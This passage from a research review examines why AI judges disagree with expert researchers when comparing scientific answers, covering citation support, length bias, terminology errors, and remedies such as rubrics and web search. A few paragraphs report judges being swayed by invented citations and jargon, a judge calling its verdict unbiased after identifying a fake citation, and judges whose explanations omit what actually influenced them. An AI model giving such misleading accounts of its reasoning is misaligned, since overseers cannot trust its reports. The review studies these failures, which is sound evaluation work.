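Zhao and colleagues drew 3,000 votes at random to measure citation support. They gave o4-mini each answer and the text from each paper the answer cited, and o4-mini labeled each citation as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. They merged the irrelevant and contradicting groups and entered the counts into the regression.

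Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, had done something similar for chatbots that search the web. In seven weeks, they collected about 12,000 votes from the public on questions from sports news to shopping. For roughly 800 conversations, they downloaded the cited web pages and had Gemini 2.5 Flash check each claim against its source. The table shows the coefficients from both sites and, in parentheses, the chance of winning for an answer that is one standard deviation ahead.

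| Feature | SciArena | Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting citations | 0.155 (54%) | 0.29 (57%) |
| Irrelevant citations (SciArena includes contradicting ones) | −0.154 (46%) | 0.27 (57%) |
| Number of citations | 0.039 (51%) | 0.209 (55%) |
| Length | 0.141 (54%) | 0.334 (58%) |

On Search Arena, people favoured answers with more citations almost regardless of whether the sources supported the claims, and contradicting citations had no clear effect. On SciArena, supporting citations were associated with winning, and other citations were associated with losing about as strongly. Adding one citation of each kind would roughly cancel out, which fits the near-zero coefficient for the total number of citations.

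Random voting cannot explain this difference, even though Search Arena's votes are probably noisier than SciArena's. Three experts agreed with Search Arena's users on only 68% of a sample of 100 pairs, excluding ties. But noise pulls coefficients towards zero, and Search Arena's are larger. Noise also would not turn a penalty for irrelevant citations into a reward.

The researchers' training is a plausible explanation, but the sites differ in other ways. SciArena's answers all cite research papers, and both answers in a pair draw on the same 30 texts. Search Arena's answers cite anything from news sites to social media, and a page that Gemini labelled irrelevant may still have interested the reader. The teams also used different models and instructions to label the citations.

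### How much could reading the papers add?

The coefficients allow a rough new estimate of how much a judge could gain by checking citations, assuming that the differences between answers follow a bell curve. Always choosing the answer with more supporting citations would match about 53% of votes between equally strong models. Also counting the unsupporting citations would raise this to 54–56%, depending on how closely the two counts are related.

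A judge that already matches 65% of votes would gain much less from this information, because a weak hint changes its verdict only when the judge is nearly undecided. If the hint is independent of the information the judge already uses, agreement rises by about 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Citation support would have to matter roughly ten times as much as the coefficients suggest to close the 17-point gap between o3 and a second researcher.

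The true benefit could be larger. o4-mini must have mislabelled some citations, which weakens the measured effect. The counts also give a bad citation for a side remark the same weight as one for the main claim. But doubling both coefficients to allow for these problems would raise the gain to only two or three points.

Reading the papers could also help a judge in ways that counts of supporting citations do not measure. For example, a judge with the biochar papers could notice that answer A ignored the only field study, even if all its citations were accurate.

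On the other hand, researchers' votes reflect only the problems they noticed, and some researchers probably voted without opening the cited papers. A judge that checked every citation might therefore be right more often than the researchers without agreeing with them more often.

### What people and judges reward

The SciArena regression covers only people. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues compare people with four open-weight judges on the same pairs of answers. Three of the judges are general-purpose models (Llama 3.3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3), and the fourth, Skywork, is trained specifically to judge answers. The people could open the cited sources, but the judges saw only the question and the two answers.

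The team used 12,249 SciArena pairs in which both answers had citations and the researcher picked a winner. It also used 169 pairs from ResearchQA. For each pair, the team measured differences in several features:

- Citation count is the number of citations in an answer.
- Citation diversity is higher when an answer spreads its citations over many papers. The team measures it with Shannon entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of citations that go to paper i. Eight citations to eight papers score 3. Eight citations score about 1.5 if five go to one paper and the rest go to three others.
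- Unique content is the share of an answer's meaning that the other answer does not cover, as estimated by a language model.
- Length is the number of characters.

For SciArena, the regression also allows the effects to vary with the subject, the type of question and the models that wrote the answers. As a check, the team ranked the answering models by the strengths it estimated from people's votes, and this ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.92 with SciArena's leaderboard.

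The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning rises or falls when it is one standard deviation ahead on a feature. Values in parentheses are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

| Feature | People | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SciArena** | | | | | |
| Citation diversity | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| Citation count | −3.5 | −2.1 | (+1.4) | (−0.4) | −12.8 |
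| Length | (−1.2) | +10.1 | +11.1 | +9.4 | (0.0) |
| Unique content | +4.2 | +11.3 | +13.5 | +18.0 | +9.2 |
| **ResearchQA** | | | | | |
| Citation diversity | +11.7 | +7.8 | +8.8 | (+4.4) | (+0.3) |
| Citation count | −6.5 | (+0.7) | (+1.5) | (−0.7) | (−2.3) |
| Mismatched references | −10.1 | (+0.1) | (−2.3) | (+0.4) | (+1.2) |
| Length | +21.4 | +9.1 | +11.2 | +5.9 | (+2.0) |
| Unique content | (−0.2) | (+1.1) | (+2.8) | +7.2 | (+0.7) |

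On SciArena, the three general-purpose judges strongly favoured longer answers, while the researchers showed no clear preference. The fourth judge, Skywork, had no preference for length but penalised answers with many citations far more than the researchers did. All four judges rewarded diverse citations and unique content more than the researchers did. Neither the researchers nor the judges clearly preferred newer or older papers.

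Some effects may be larger for the AI judges than for people because the judges are more consistent. A person's vote depends on many things the team did not measure, which makes any one feature look less important. But this would only shrink a preference for length, not remove it. Given the margin of error, people's preference for longer answers is at most about one point, compared with nine to eleven points for the three judges.

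A judge can see all of these features without the cited papers, by counting characters and citations in the answers. Much of the measured difference between judges and researchers is therefore in how they weigh information that both have.

### Mismatched references

Mismatched references are an even clearer case. ResearchQA's answers cite papers by number and list them at the end. Sometimes an answer cites number 7 but the list has no seventh entry, or the list includes a paper that the answer never cites. An answer with one standard deviation more of these mismatches was 10.1 points less likely to win people's votes, but none of the judges clearly penalised them. The judges could have found the mismatches by comparing the numbers in the text with the list, so lack of access to the papers does not explain the lack of a clear penalty.

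This result is less certain than the SciArena figures. With only 169 pairs, the true penalty could be from 3 to 17 points. Every pair also compares the same two systems, and the regression has no term for which system wrote the answer. If people preferred one system for other reasons, and that system made fewer mismatches, the mismatches would appear to matter more than they do.

The same problem may explain why people seemed to favour length so strongly on ResearchQA but not on SciArena. If the system they preferred also wrote longer answers, part of their preference for that system would appear in the regression as a preference for length.

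### Why the two SciArena analyses differ

Hou and colleagues found that researchers preferred fewer citations and had no clear preference for length. Zhao and colleagues found a coefficient near zero for citation count and a positive one for length. Both groups used data from the same website but asked different questions.

Hou and colleagues estimate the effect of citation count while holding diversity constant. When an answer has more citations but the same diversity, the extra citations mostly repeat papers it has already cited. Researchers may dislike this repetition even if they like to see more papers. Zhao and colleagues do not separate citation count from diversity, so in their estimate a preference for variety may offset a dislike of repetition.

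Sampling error could account for some of the rest. If Zhao and colleagues estimated the citation-count coefficient from the same 3,000 votes as the support coefficients, its margin of error would be about 0.07. The estimate of 0.039 could then reflect a small positive effect, a small negative effect or no effect.

Length and content are also hard to separate, because longer answers usually contain more that the other answer leaves out. Hou and colleagues hold unique content constant, so their estimate measures whether researchers like extra words that add little new information. Zhao and colleagues' positive coefficient on length may partly reflect a preference for the extra content.

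The teams also prepared the data differently. Zhao and colleagues included ties, while Hou and colleagues excluded them. Hou and colleagues used the plain difference between the two answers' values, whereas Zhao and colleagues, if they followed LMSYS's formula, divided that difference by the sum of the two values.

### Why correlations cannot settle the cause

Neither analysis shows that researchers voted for an answer because its citations supported its claims. In the biochar example, the soil scientist might prefer answer B because it is cautious and distinguishes laboratory results from field results. A model that writes carefully probably also cites carefully, so answer B would have more supporting citations too. The regression would then find a positive association between citation support and votes, even if the scientist never looked at a citation.

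The Bradley–Terry model removes only part of this problem. It adjusts for each AI model's average strength, but the same AI model can answer one question carefully and the next carelessly. For this reason, Hou et al. and Miroyan et al. both describe their results as correlations.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would replace one supporting paper in a good answer with an irrelevant one, leaving every sentence unchanged. They would then ask some experts to compare the original with a rival answer and others to compare the altered version with the same rival. Any difference between the two groups' votes would come from the citation. Giving only half the experts access to the papers would also show whether they need to read them to notice the change.

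### Damaging the reference lists

Hou and colleagues ran a related experiment on the four judges but not on people. For each ResearchQA pair, they damaged the reference list of one randomly chosen answer and left its text and numbered citations unchanged. They then measured how much less often each judge chose the damaged answer than the original.

In separate tests, the team changed publication years to future years, changed them to wrong past years, and shuffled the words in each title. Each change made every judge 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points less likely to choose the answer. Swapping the web links between references, so that each title led to the wrong paper, lowered preference by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the drop was statistically clear only for Gemma and Skywork.

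These changes often affected which answer a judge chose. The team looked at cases where a judge had originally preferred the same answer in both presentation orders. After the team shuffled the titles, the judge chose the other answer in at least one order in 36% to 46% of these cases. With wrong past years, the range was 37% to 67%, depending on the judge.

The references therefore affect the judges' verdicts, but the judges respond more to how a reference looks than to whether it leads to the right paper. They can detect a scrambled title, but usually cannot detect a wrong link without opening the page. The results for years also suggest that the judges are not simply checking for errors. For every judge, wrong past years lowered preference more than future years did, by 2.7 to 9.2 points, even though a paper cannot come from the future. Some judges may not have the current date, or old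 dates may make the sources look outdated.

The comparison with swapped links is not entirely fair. A wrong link does less damage than a scrambled title, because a reader can still use the correct title to look for the paper. None of the tests changed whether a cited paper supports the claim. The tests also had no human comparison, so it is unclear whether researchers would have reacted differently.

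### Can models check a citation when they have the source?

Giving judges the papers will help only if they can tell whether a paper supports a claim. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,453 citations, mostly from machine-learning research. Eight models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, received a sentence containing a citation and the relevant passage from the cited paper, and had to label the citation as correct or choose one of nine types of error.

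With reasoning turned on, the models reportedly judged whether citations were correct with 95% to 98% accuracy. Calling every citation incorrect would have given 65% accuracy.

These scores may be too high, because they conflict with other figures in the same study. The models had F1 scores of 0.78 to 0.86 for recognising correct citations. An F1 score combines how many of the correct citations a model finds with how often it is right when it calls one correct. With 504 correct citations in the data, those scores would put overall accuracy at roughly 80% to 91%. The team says it calculated both sets of figures from the same predictions, so at least one set must be wrong.

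The errors were also easier to spot than many real ones. The annotators created the incorrect citations by distorting correct ones, for example by changing a number or reversing a finding. In 431 of the 949, the passage contained nothing to support the claim.

The models had more trouble naming subtle errors. Their F1 scores were 0.28 to 0.53 for claims broader than the evidence, and 0.19 to 0.43 for claims the passage only partly supported. A model that chose the wrong type of error might still have recognised that the citation was incorrect. In some cases, though, models silently corrected an odd term or a wrong name before judging the sentence, and so missed the error.

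Models and people agree less often on citations that AI systems produce in normal use. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and a human assessor each judge whether a cited passage gave full, partial or no support to a sentence in an AI answer to a web search. They chose the same label for 56% of 6,742 citations. After correcting for chance agreement, based on how often each used the three labels, kappa is about 0.33.

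GPT-4o was more lenient than the assessors, finding no support in 18% of cases compared with their 35%. Hwang and colleagues found the same leniency on computer-science reports.

But the human labels were not always better. When another person carefully reassessed 537 citations, they agreed more with GPT-4o than with the original assessors. In a separate set of 4,165 citations, assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and their agreement with it rose to 72%. Some of this increase may come from assessors deferring to the model.

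People can agree closely on whether a citation supports a claim when the evidence is short and specific. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), AI systems had to support medical claims with exact quotations. Two of the study's authors checked whether the quotations supported the claims, and their kappa was 0.85. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the study's main checker, had a kappa of 0.79 with GPT-5-mini and 0.65 with Grok 4.3, so the models' judgments of support differed even when they were given the evidence.

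Such differences affect how many bad citations a checker finds. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations to real sources in answers to biomedical questions. One model classified 15.9% of the citations as not supporting the claim, while another classified 10.6% that way. The first model also rated 46.7% as only partly supporting the claim. A judge with access to the papers would still have to decide how much to penalise these partly supported claims, and researchers may choose a different penalty.

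## Case analyses: terminology, detail and structure

A regression on citation counts and answer length can't show whether an answer uses a technical term correctly. Zhao and colleagues therefore also read individual SciArena answers to see what o3, the top-ranked model, did well and where models failed.

### What reviewers praised in o3's answers

The team sampled 200 votes between o3 and other leading models, focusing on engineering. They reported that o3 explained cited papers more fully, used more precise terminology, organised its answers more clearly and covered more material.

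One question was about low-bit attention, which makes language models cheaper to run by storing some of their numbers less precisely. Claude Opus 4 wrote that the technique causes trouble at three levels of the model. o3 named the affected components, which the reviewer took as a sign of deeper understanding. Here "precise terminology" meant both being specific and using technical words.

The reviewers' explanations are not always reliable. On a question about widely used forecasting tools for cloud computing, the reviewer preferred o3's broader answer and faulted Gemini 2.5 Flash's answer for citing nothing after 2023, although it cites a 2024 paper. Gemini's answer also included a caveat that the literature rarely names widely adopted tools, while o3's answer described its list as the most commonly adopted without giving usage figures. A reader who valued caution could have voted for Gemini.

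The reviewers looked for o3's strengths and don't report how often its rivals' answers shared them. A judge also doesn't need specialist knowledge to see better organisation and broader coverage, and the judges in the citation study rewarded content that the other answer lacked. These strengths give little reason to expect judges and researchers to disagree.

### Five kinds of failure

The team also studied 100 failures, drawn from pairs that the voter called "both bad" and pairs in which a top-three model lost to a lower-ranked one. The table gives the published example of each type.

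| Failure | Subject of the question | Reviewer's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Not answering | How precision nutrition is changing research on poultry feed | Describes the benefits of precision nutrition, not the change in research |
| Conflict with a cited paper | Whether researchers formed new partnerships during the pandemic | Relies on a study of emergency managers, not researchers |
| Lack of detail | Literary devices that symbolise technology in cyberpunk | Leans on one character and doesn't explain how the devices work |
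| Misunderstood terminology | The difference between LCOE and LCOA | Gives the wrong meaning of LCOA |
| Incoherent structure | Which plants to combine for treating wastewater | Lists species and removal rates without explaining when to choose them |

A judge could detect some of these problems without the papers. For example, the answer about the pandemic mentions "emergency management leaders" in its second sentence about the study. The wastewater answer may be harder to judge because it contains many exact figures, such as 98.83% removal of chromium. A judge that treats detail as a sign of clarity, as GPT-4 did with dietary advice, might prefer it.

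The model judges probably never evaluated these five pairs. All five answers came from models outside the top three, so under the sampling rule their pairs most likely received "both bad" votes, and SciArena-Eval leaves out pairs with that vote.

### The LCOE and LCOA example

A researcher asked, "What is the difference between LCOE and LCOA?" LCOE is the levelized cost of electricity, the average cost of a unit of power over a plant's lifetime. All levelized costs have the same form:

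levelized cost = discounted lifetime costs / discounted lifetime output.

Discounting gives less weight to costs and output in later years. For LCOE, the output is megawatt-hours of electricity.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet took LCOA to mean the levelized cost of ammonia, which measures output in tonnes of ammonia. The reviewer took it to mean the levelized cost of abatement, which measures output in tonnes of carbon dioxide (or the equivalent in other greenhouse gases) kept out of the atmosphere. Suppose a wind farm's discounted totals are $60 million in costs, 1 million megawatt-hours generated and 500,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide avoided. Its LCOE is $60 per megawatt-hour and its levelized cost of abatement is $120 per tonne, but it has no levelized cost of ammonia because it doesn't produce ammonia.

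Nothing in Claude's answer looks wrong if LCOA means the levelized cost of ammonia. The answer defines both costs, describes how a plant makes ammonia and explains that electricity is a large part of the cost. It adds that a change of £0.89 per megawatt-hour in LCOE changes LCOA by £10 per tonne. This implies that a tonne of ammonia takes about 11 megawatt-hours, which is realistic for plants that make it from water and renewable electricity. Three of the six references are about ammonia, and one has "Levelized Cost of Ammonia" in its title. A judge that checked the arithmetic and the citations might become more confident in the answer.

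A judge would have to know that LCOA has two meanings, and have some evidence of which one the researcher intended, to notice the problem. The reviewer wrote that LCOA means abatement "in this discussion", but the published question is a single sentence with no surrounding discussion. Someone who works on climate policy might assume abatement, while a fertiliser or hydrogen specialist might assume ammonia. Even a judge that knew both meanings might have to guess from the question and the two answers, and could reasonably prefer an answer that explained both meanings.

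The judge therefore made this error partly because it lacked context. More knowledge of energy economics would not fully fix the error, but telling the judge the researcher's field might.

### Experts checking answers about their own papers

Experts can check an answer more thoroughly when they wrote the papers it describes. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* to list 20 error patterns in seven categories: incorrect answers, invented information, incomplete answers, misread questions, poor synthesis, formatting problems and system failures.

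Two scientists wrote 68 questions about their own papers, and Mixtral, a small open-weight model, answered them using passages from those papers. The scientists and a language-model developer described what was wrong with each answer, and the team grouped their comments into error patterns. Ten more scientists at NASA then each wrote 12 questions about three of their own papers. They read the answers aloud and voiced their reactions, first freely and then with a checklist based on the error patterns.

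One of the invented terms resembles the LCOA case. When asked about "BVI noise", the model expanded BVI as "Boundary Value Problem" instead of "Blade Vortex Interaction", a source of helicopter noise, and based its explanation on that mistake. But this error is easier to catch because the initials don't match and the paper gives the correct meaning.

Only one of the ten scientists mentioned a wrongly defined or invented term before seeing the checklist, and none added one afterwards. All ten mentioned misinterpretations of a paper, and eight mentioned answers that missed the main point. This suggests that terminology errors were rare or that even authors overlooked them. The scientists certainly overlooked other errors, since one noticed invented citation details without help and the group identified eight more instances with the checklist.

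Eight scientists complained of missing detail, eight complained of wordiness, and at least six complained of both. They wanted the details that mattered to the question. One answer correctly listed four measurements of a microphone's performance but left out the test conditions, without which the results mean little.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues expect that software can check citations and notation but can't reliably recognise a missed main point or a false technical explanation. They did not test a model judge, and models larger than Mixtral may make different mistakes.

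### Can models spot a misused term?

A judge can only penalise a terminology error that it recognises. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (Ejaz, Peña and Herbold, 2026) tested five models on 4,618 definitions from an international standard, along with altered versions. Some alterations removed a phrase, such as "of a neural network" from the definition of a hyperparameter, and others replaced key words. Most models caught the altered definitions but also rejected many correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, often identified a flaw but accepted the definition anyway.

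A general tendency to reject definitions might do little harm in a pairwise comparison, because it would count against both answers. *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2025) tested comparisons directly. It took 1,001 popular answers from a science forum and used a model to either reverse a claim or swap one term for another, such as "DNA" for "RNA". People checked that each altered answer was still fluent but now false. The models then saw the original and altered answers together and had to tell which was which. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, GPT-4o was right 60% of the time, and the best of the nine models, Gemma-3-12B, was right 71% of the time.

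Newer models might do better, and some of the alterations may be debatable, since three annotators checking a sample agreed on only about 73% of their decisions. The test also differs from the LCOA case because swapping DNA for RNA makes a sentence false, whereas Claude's sentences about ammonia could all be true.

Judges also miss false technical rules. *EngTrace* (2025) planted 60 errors in engineering solutions, each misstating a rule, criterion or formula without changing any numbers. Four model judges marked at most about a third of them as errors. But a judge with a correct answer to compare against can penalize wrong terms. *BIOME-Bench* (2025) replaced key molecules or relationships in explanations of biological processes. Qwen3-32B gave the altered explanations an average score of 2.82 out of 5, compared with 4.89 for rewordings that kept the meaning.

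### Do jargon and a confident tone sway judges?

A judge might also mistake technical language for expertise. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a technical and a plain version of answers to 100 general chat questions. For instance, a plain statement that exercise helps blood pressure became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Crowdworkers preferred the technical version 20.9% of the time, compared with 47.5% for four reward models.

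The reward models thus showed almost no preference for or against jargon, which people clearly disliked. The team also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, three general-purpose models, as judges. They differed most from people's preferences on length and vagueness, not jargon. The vague answers touched on many points without explaining any, and most of the questions for this test were about language-processing research. Three of the study's authors, acting as experts, supplied the human votes. These results are better evidence of a disagreement over detail than over terminology.

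The jargon result may not apply to researchers. A crowdworker may find "denitrification" off-putting, while a soil scientist may find it clearer than an everyday description.

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a show of authority can make judges choose wrong answers. In one test, they added scholarly jargon, the names of institutions and invented citations to wrong answers and left the correct answers plain. In another, they made the wrong answers sound certain and the correct ones hesitant. The table shows how often each judge still chose the correct answer.

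| Judge | Wrong answer has citations and jargon | Wrong answer sounds certain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 99.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 92.8% |

Both tests used questions from the same collection, so the high scores in the last column suggest that the judges could usually identify the correct answer. The citations and jargon often misled them, but a confident tone rarely did. When Claude reviewed its mistakes, it usually identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still called its verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

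The study does not separate the effect of jargon from that of citations, so citations alone could account for the whole effect. On SciArena, both answers cite real papers from the same search, which leaves less room for this effect.

Asking judges why they chose an answer may not reveal these influences. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), labelling an answer as written by an expert rather than an unknown author shifted GPT-4o's choices by 18 points. The judges' explanations almost never mentioned such labels.

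### Which mistakes do judges make?

The SciArena cases explain why a reviewer found one answer better or worse, but Zhao and colleagues do not match them with judges' verdicts, so they do not show why a judge disagreed. No published study sorts the judges' errors on SciArena-Eval by type, so the idea that terminology causes the disagreements remains a hypothesis.

Researchers have categorized AI judges' errors in other settings. For *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian-language test of how well models remember users, a linguist reviewed 77 errors by one judge and 96 by another. The most common error was misidentifying the central part of the answer. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, the judge sometimes accepted generic answers that people marked down for not naming a specific body, such as a ministry. It also rejected answers for giving more detail than the official reference.

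*LongRecall* (2025), which comes closer to long expert answers, examines disagreements between people and models over whether answers to experts' questions covered the points in a reference. Some disagreements were about scope, as when people accepted a broader economic analysis that the models rejected as off the reference's topic. Others were about whether an answer that expressed an idea differently from the reference still showed professional understanding.

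In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in short explanations of medical, legal, scientific and other questions to measure which types judges miss. The errors were invented facts, reversed reasoning, overstated claims and missing qualifications. Most of the seven judges scored above 90% on most measures. On 245 harder cases, which at least one judge had got wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was correct 89.7% of the time overall but only 59.2% when the error was a missing qualification.

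Answer A in the biochar example has this kind of fault because it ignores the field study. Judges may therefore miss an omission that matters to an expert, even when they catch false statements. But Li and colleagues did not include terminology as a type of error, and the rate of planted errors may differ from the rate in real answers.

Terminology errors would have to be common to explain the whole 17-point gap between o3 and a second researcher. Suppose that on pairs decided by terminology, the second researcher always matched the vote and o3 guessed, and that the two matched votes equally often on all other pairs. Pairs decided by terminology would then have to make up about 34% of the total. Even if o3 always chose wrongly on them, they would have to make up 17%. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many of their 100 failures involved terminology.

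### How to test the terminology explanation

An experiment could change the meaning of one term while leaving the style intact. Answer B in the biochar example names denitrification and describes it correctly. Researchers could prepare three other versions:

- A misused term: the answer still says "denitrification" but describes microbes turning ammonium into nitrate, which is a different process called nitrification.
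- A reworded answer: the term and its meaning stay the same, but the sentence changes by about as much as in the misused version.
- A plain answer: the description stays correct, but the technical term disappears.

Soil scientists and model judges would compare each version with answer A, and different scientists would see different versions. Researchers would repeat this with many questions and fields, keeping length and citations the same. If model judges miss terminology errors, the version with the misused term should lose votes from scientists but not from model judges. If model judges favor jargon, the plain version should lose votes from them but not from scientists. The reworded version would show how much any edit affects the votes.

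As a further test, researchers could give judges a short glossary. If the judges then penalised the misused term, they had probably lacked the definition or failed to apply it. For ambiguous abbreviations such as LCOA, researchers could instead tell the judges which field the question came from.

The experiment need not be large if the effect is strong. If a misused term lowered the share of scientists choosing answer B from 50% to 30%, about 93 independent votes on each of the two versions would give an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Detecting a 10-point drop with the same probability would take about 390 votes on each version.

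## What raises agreement, and what that says about the causes

Giving the judge a glossary would test whether it disagrees with experts because it doesn't know the terminology. To address some of the other possible causes, researchers have already reworded prompts, added rubrics and web search, shown judges past expert votes, and trained models on expert ratings. If a remedy raises agreement more than a suitable control does, the judge probably lacked what the remedy supplied.

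### Rewording the prompt

A judge may have the right knowledge and standards but not use them because the prompt asks for a quick verdict. Hou and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt for their four judges on SciArena pairs. In one, they told the judge to reason step by step before choosing, and in the other, they told it not to let length influence the evaluation. The table shows how many verdicts stayed the same.

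| Change to the prompt | Qwen | Gemma | Llama | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason step by step | 90% | 84% | 88% | 95% |
| Ignore length | 98% | 97% | 97% | 99% |

These figures compare each judge with itself, not with researchers, so they don't show whether the new verdicts were better. Reasoning step by step changed 16% of Gemma's verdicts, so it could have raised agreement with researchers by at most 16 points, and only if every change corrected a mistake. If 60% of the changes were corrections and the rest were new mistakes, the gain would be about three points.

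The warning about length changed even fewer verdicts, 2% to 3%, although Llama, Gemma and Qwen strongly favoured longer answers. If differences in length follow a bell curve, removing that preference completely would change roughly 8% of their verdicts, so the warning probably removed no more than about a third of the preference. In the health study, telling GPT-4 to act as an expert also had little effect, equivalent to one verdict in 25.

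### Adding a rubric

Yifei and colleagues tried to supply knowledge that judges might lack. For each ResearchQA question, GPT-4.1-mini wrote a rubric of up to eight items. About 61% of the items came from survey articles and the rest from the model's memory.

The judge scores how well each answer covers each item, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (completely). It also picks the better answer directly, once in each presentation order. Each of these two verdicts is worth 4 points to the answer it favours:

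score = 4 × (direct verdicts won) + sum of rubric scores.

Here is how this might work for the two biochar answers, with an invented rubric and scores:

| Rubric item | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| States how much emissions fall | 4 | 2 |
| Explains the role of denitrification | 0 | 4 |
| Compares laboratory and field results | 0 | 4 |
| Gives the length of the studies | 0 | 4 |
| Discusses soil type | 0 | 3 |
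| Mentions other effects of biochar | 4 | 0 |
| Rubric total | 8 | 17 |
| Direct verdicts | 8 | 0 |
| Final score | 16 | 17 |

The judge prefers A in both orders, but B wins on the final score. The rubric totals can outweigh two matching direct verdicts only if they differ by more than 8 points. If the judge picks a different answer in each order, the direct verdicts cancel out and the rubric totals determine the winner.

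This is the method that narrowed GPT-4.1-mini's shortfall from 12.7 to 9.6 points. Only about 170 pairs had a clear winner, so the gain amounts to roughly five pairs and could be due to chance. But rubrics also helped the other two judges. Prometheus 2, an open-weight judge, did as well with a rubric as Claude Sonnet 4 did without one.

Rubrics written entirely from the model's memory add no outside knowledge, yet they also improved on the direct verdicts, so part of the gain probably came from checking the answers point by point. The mixed rubrics worked best for most judges, which suggests that the surveys also helped.

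The rubric may have raised agreement partly by rewarding length, since longer answers tend to cover more rubric items and ResearchQA's experts strongly favoured them. If so, it would help less on SciArena, where researchers showed no clear preference for length once content was held constant.

Even with a rubric, a judge may apply it differently from an expert. GPT-4.1-mini rated items as completely covered 26.0% of the time, compared with 12.3% for the experts.

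### Letting the judge search the web

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) built a judge that can check facts online (*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*). It splits each answer into separate claims, rewrites each claim so it makes sense alone, and searches the web for evidence. A model then uses the results to pick the better answer.

The team had GPT-4o-mini write two long factual answers to each question, then added errors to one by hand. When asked only which answer was better, GPT-4o picked the one without the added errors 63% of the time. The search system did so 81% of the time, which suggests that the judge needed outside evidence.

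But GPT-4o reached 78% without searching when given a more detailed prompt with instructions to write its own answer first and compare the two answers with it. So most of the improvement was possible with knowledge the model already had, which fits the earlier evidence that judges don't always use the knowledge they have.

The study doesn't show how much search would add to the detailed prompt. The team reports 80% for a version that combines them, but this is the same search system that scored 81%, except that it uses the detailed prompt when it predicts that no tool would help. That happened on at most 2.2% of pairs in the tests of facts, maths and code.

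Tools made a larger difference in programming. With the detailed prompt, the judge picked the correct program 38% of the time, worse than guessing. A system that could run the code picked correctly 72% of the time. All the incorrect programs came from GPT-4, and the team suspects that the judges favoured a style like their own. Running the code may have helped by overriding that preference as well as by supplying evidence.

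None of these tests used expert preferences. A researcher might prefer an answer with a small factual error if it explains the field better, so a judge could get better at finding errors without agreeing more with researchers. Hou and colleagues recommend giving judges the cited documents, but they did not test the idea.

Incomplete sources can also make a judge worse. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges could tell if a newer document had replaced a cited one. With a complete record of replacements, the judges were nearly as accurate as a simple lookup. When the researchers removed some entries, the judges caught markedly fewer of those replacements than they had when they saw only the documents' texts. Labelling the record as unverified or incomplete largely restored the performance of three of the four judges, but also brought back their false alarms.

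The same could happen if a judge sees only excerpts from a cited paper and treats a missing result as evidence that the paper doesn't report it. To check, researchers could give a judge the passages behind each pair of SciArena answers, with and without a warning that they are excerpts, and measure its agreement with the votes.

### Showing the judge past expert votes

A judge might know a field well and still not know what its experts value. The LitReview Arena team tried to teach it with LitJudge, a method that adds three kinds of material to the prompt:

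- up to three past comparisons of drafts with a similar structure, based on their headings and the opening sentences of their paragraphs
- up to three past comparisons on similar topics
- up to three research gaps taken from drafts written by people.

Each past comparison includes both drafts and the experts' verdicts on all five questions. As a control, the team gave the judge the same number of examples chosen at random. The table shows the Spearman correlation between the experts' and Qwen3-235B's rankings of the ten kinds of draft.

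| Question | No examples | Random examples | LitJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall utility | 0.467 | 0.634 | 0.792 |
| Literature coverage | 0.552 | 0.484 | 0.576 |
| Claim support | 0.442 | 0.554 | 0.673 |
| Structure | 0.467 | 0.583 | 0.649 |
| Research suggestions | 0.430 | 0.737 | 0.842 |

Random examples account for about half of the improvement on overall utility and three-quarters of the improvement on research suggestions. Most of these examples would contain little about the topic being judged, so they probably helped by showing what experts prefer. Coverage should depend most on knowing a field's papers. The examples hardly helped Qwen on coverage, but they raised GPT-5.4's correlation from 0.673 to 0.855.

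It is unclear how much Qwen improved on overall utility because, as noted earlier, the published ratings give a correlation of 0.64 without examples, not 0.467. Starting from 0.64, random examples would have added nothing and LitJudge about 0.15.

A gain of that size needn't mean a broad improvement. The correlation would rise from 0.64 to 0.78 if the human drafts, which experts ranked first, moved from eighth place to sixth and nothing else changed.

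This cannot explain how stronger models improved. With LitJudge, the correlation on overall utility rose from 0.770 to 0.952 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.809 to 0.976 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With ten entries, correlations that high require GPT-5.4 to have ranked the human drafts in the top three and Claude to have ranked them in the top two.

These results are rank correlations, although the paper calls them "agreement accuracy". It gives no accuracy on individual pairs for LitJudge, so we don't know whether Qwen improved on its original 60.6%. The paper also calls the new correlation comparable to the consistency between experts, but it measured that consistency as agreement on pairs, which is a different quantity.

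Some of the material may have made the test easier. All the research gaps came from human drafts that were also being judged, so they could have helped the judge recognise human work. A search for similar topics could also return an earlier vote on one of the same drafts. The team also tested the method on held-out AI subfields and reports that it still worked well. In a small biology trial, the correlation on overall utility rose from 0.59 to 0.88.

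### Training on expert ratings

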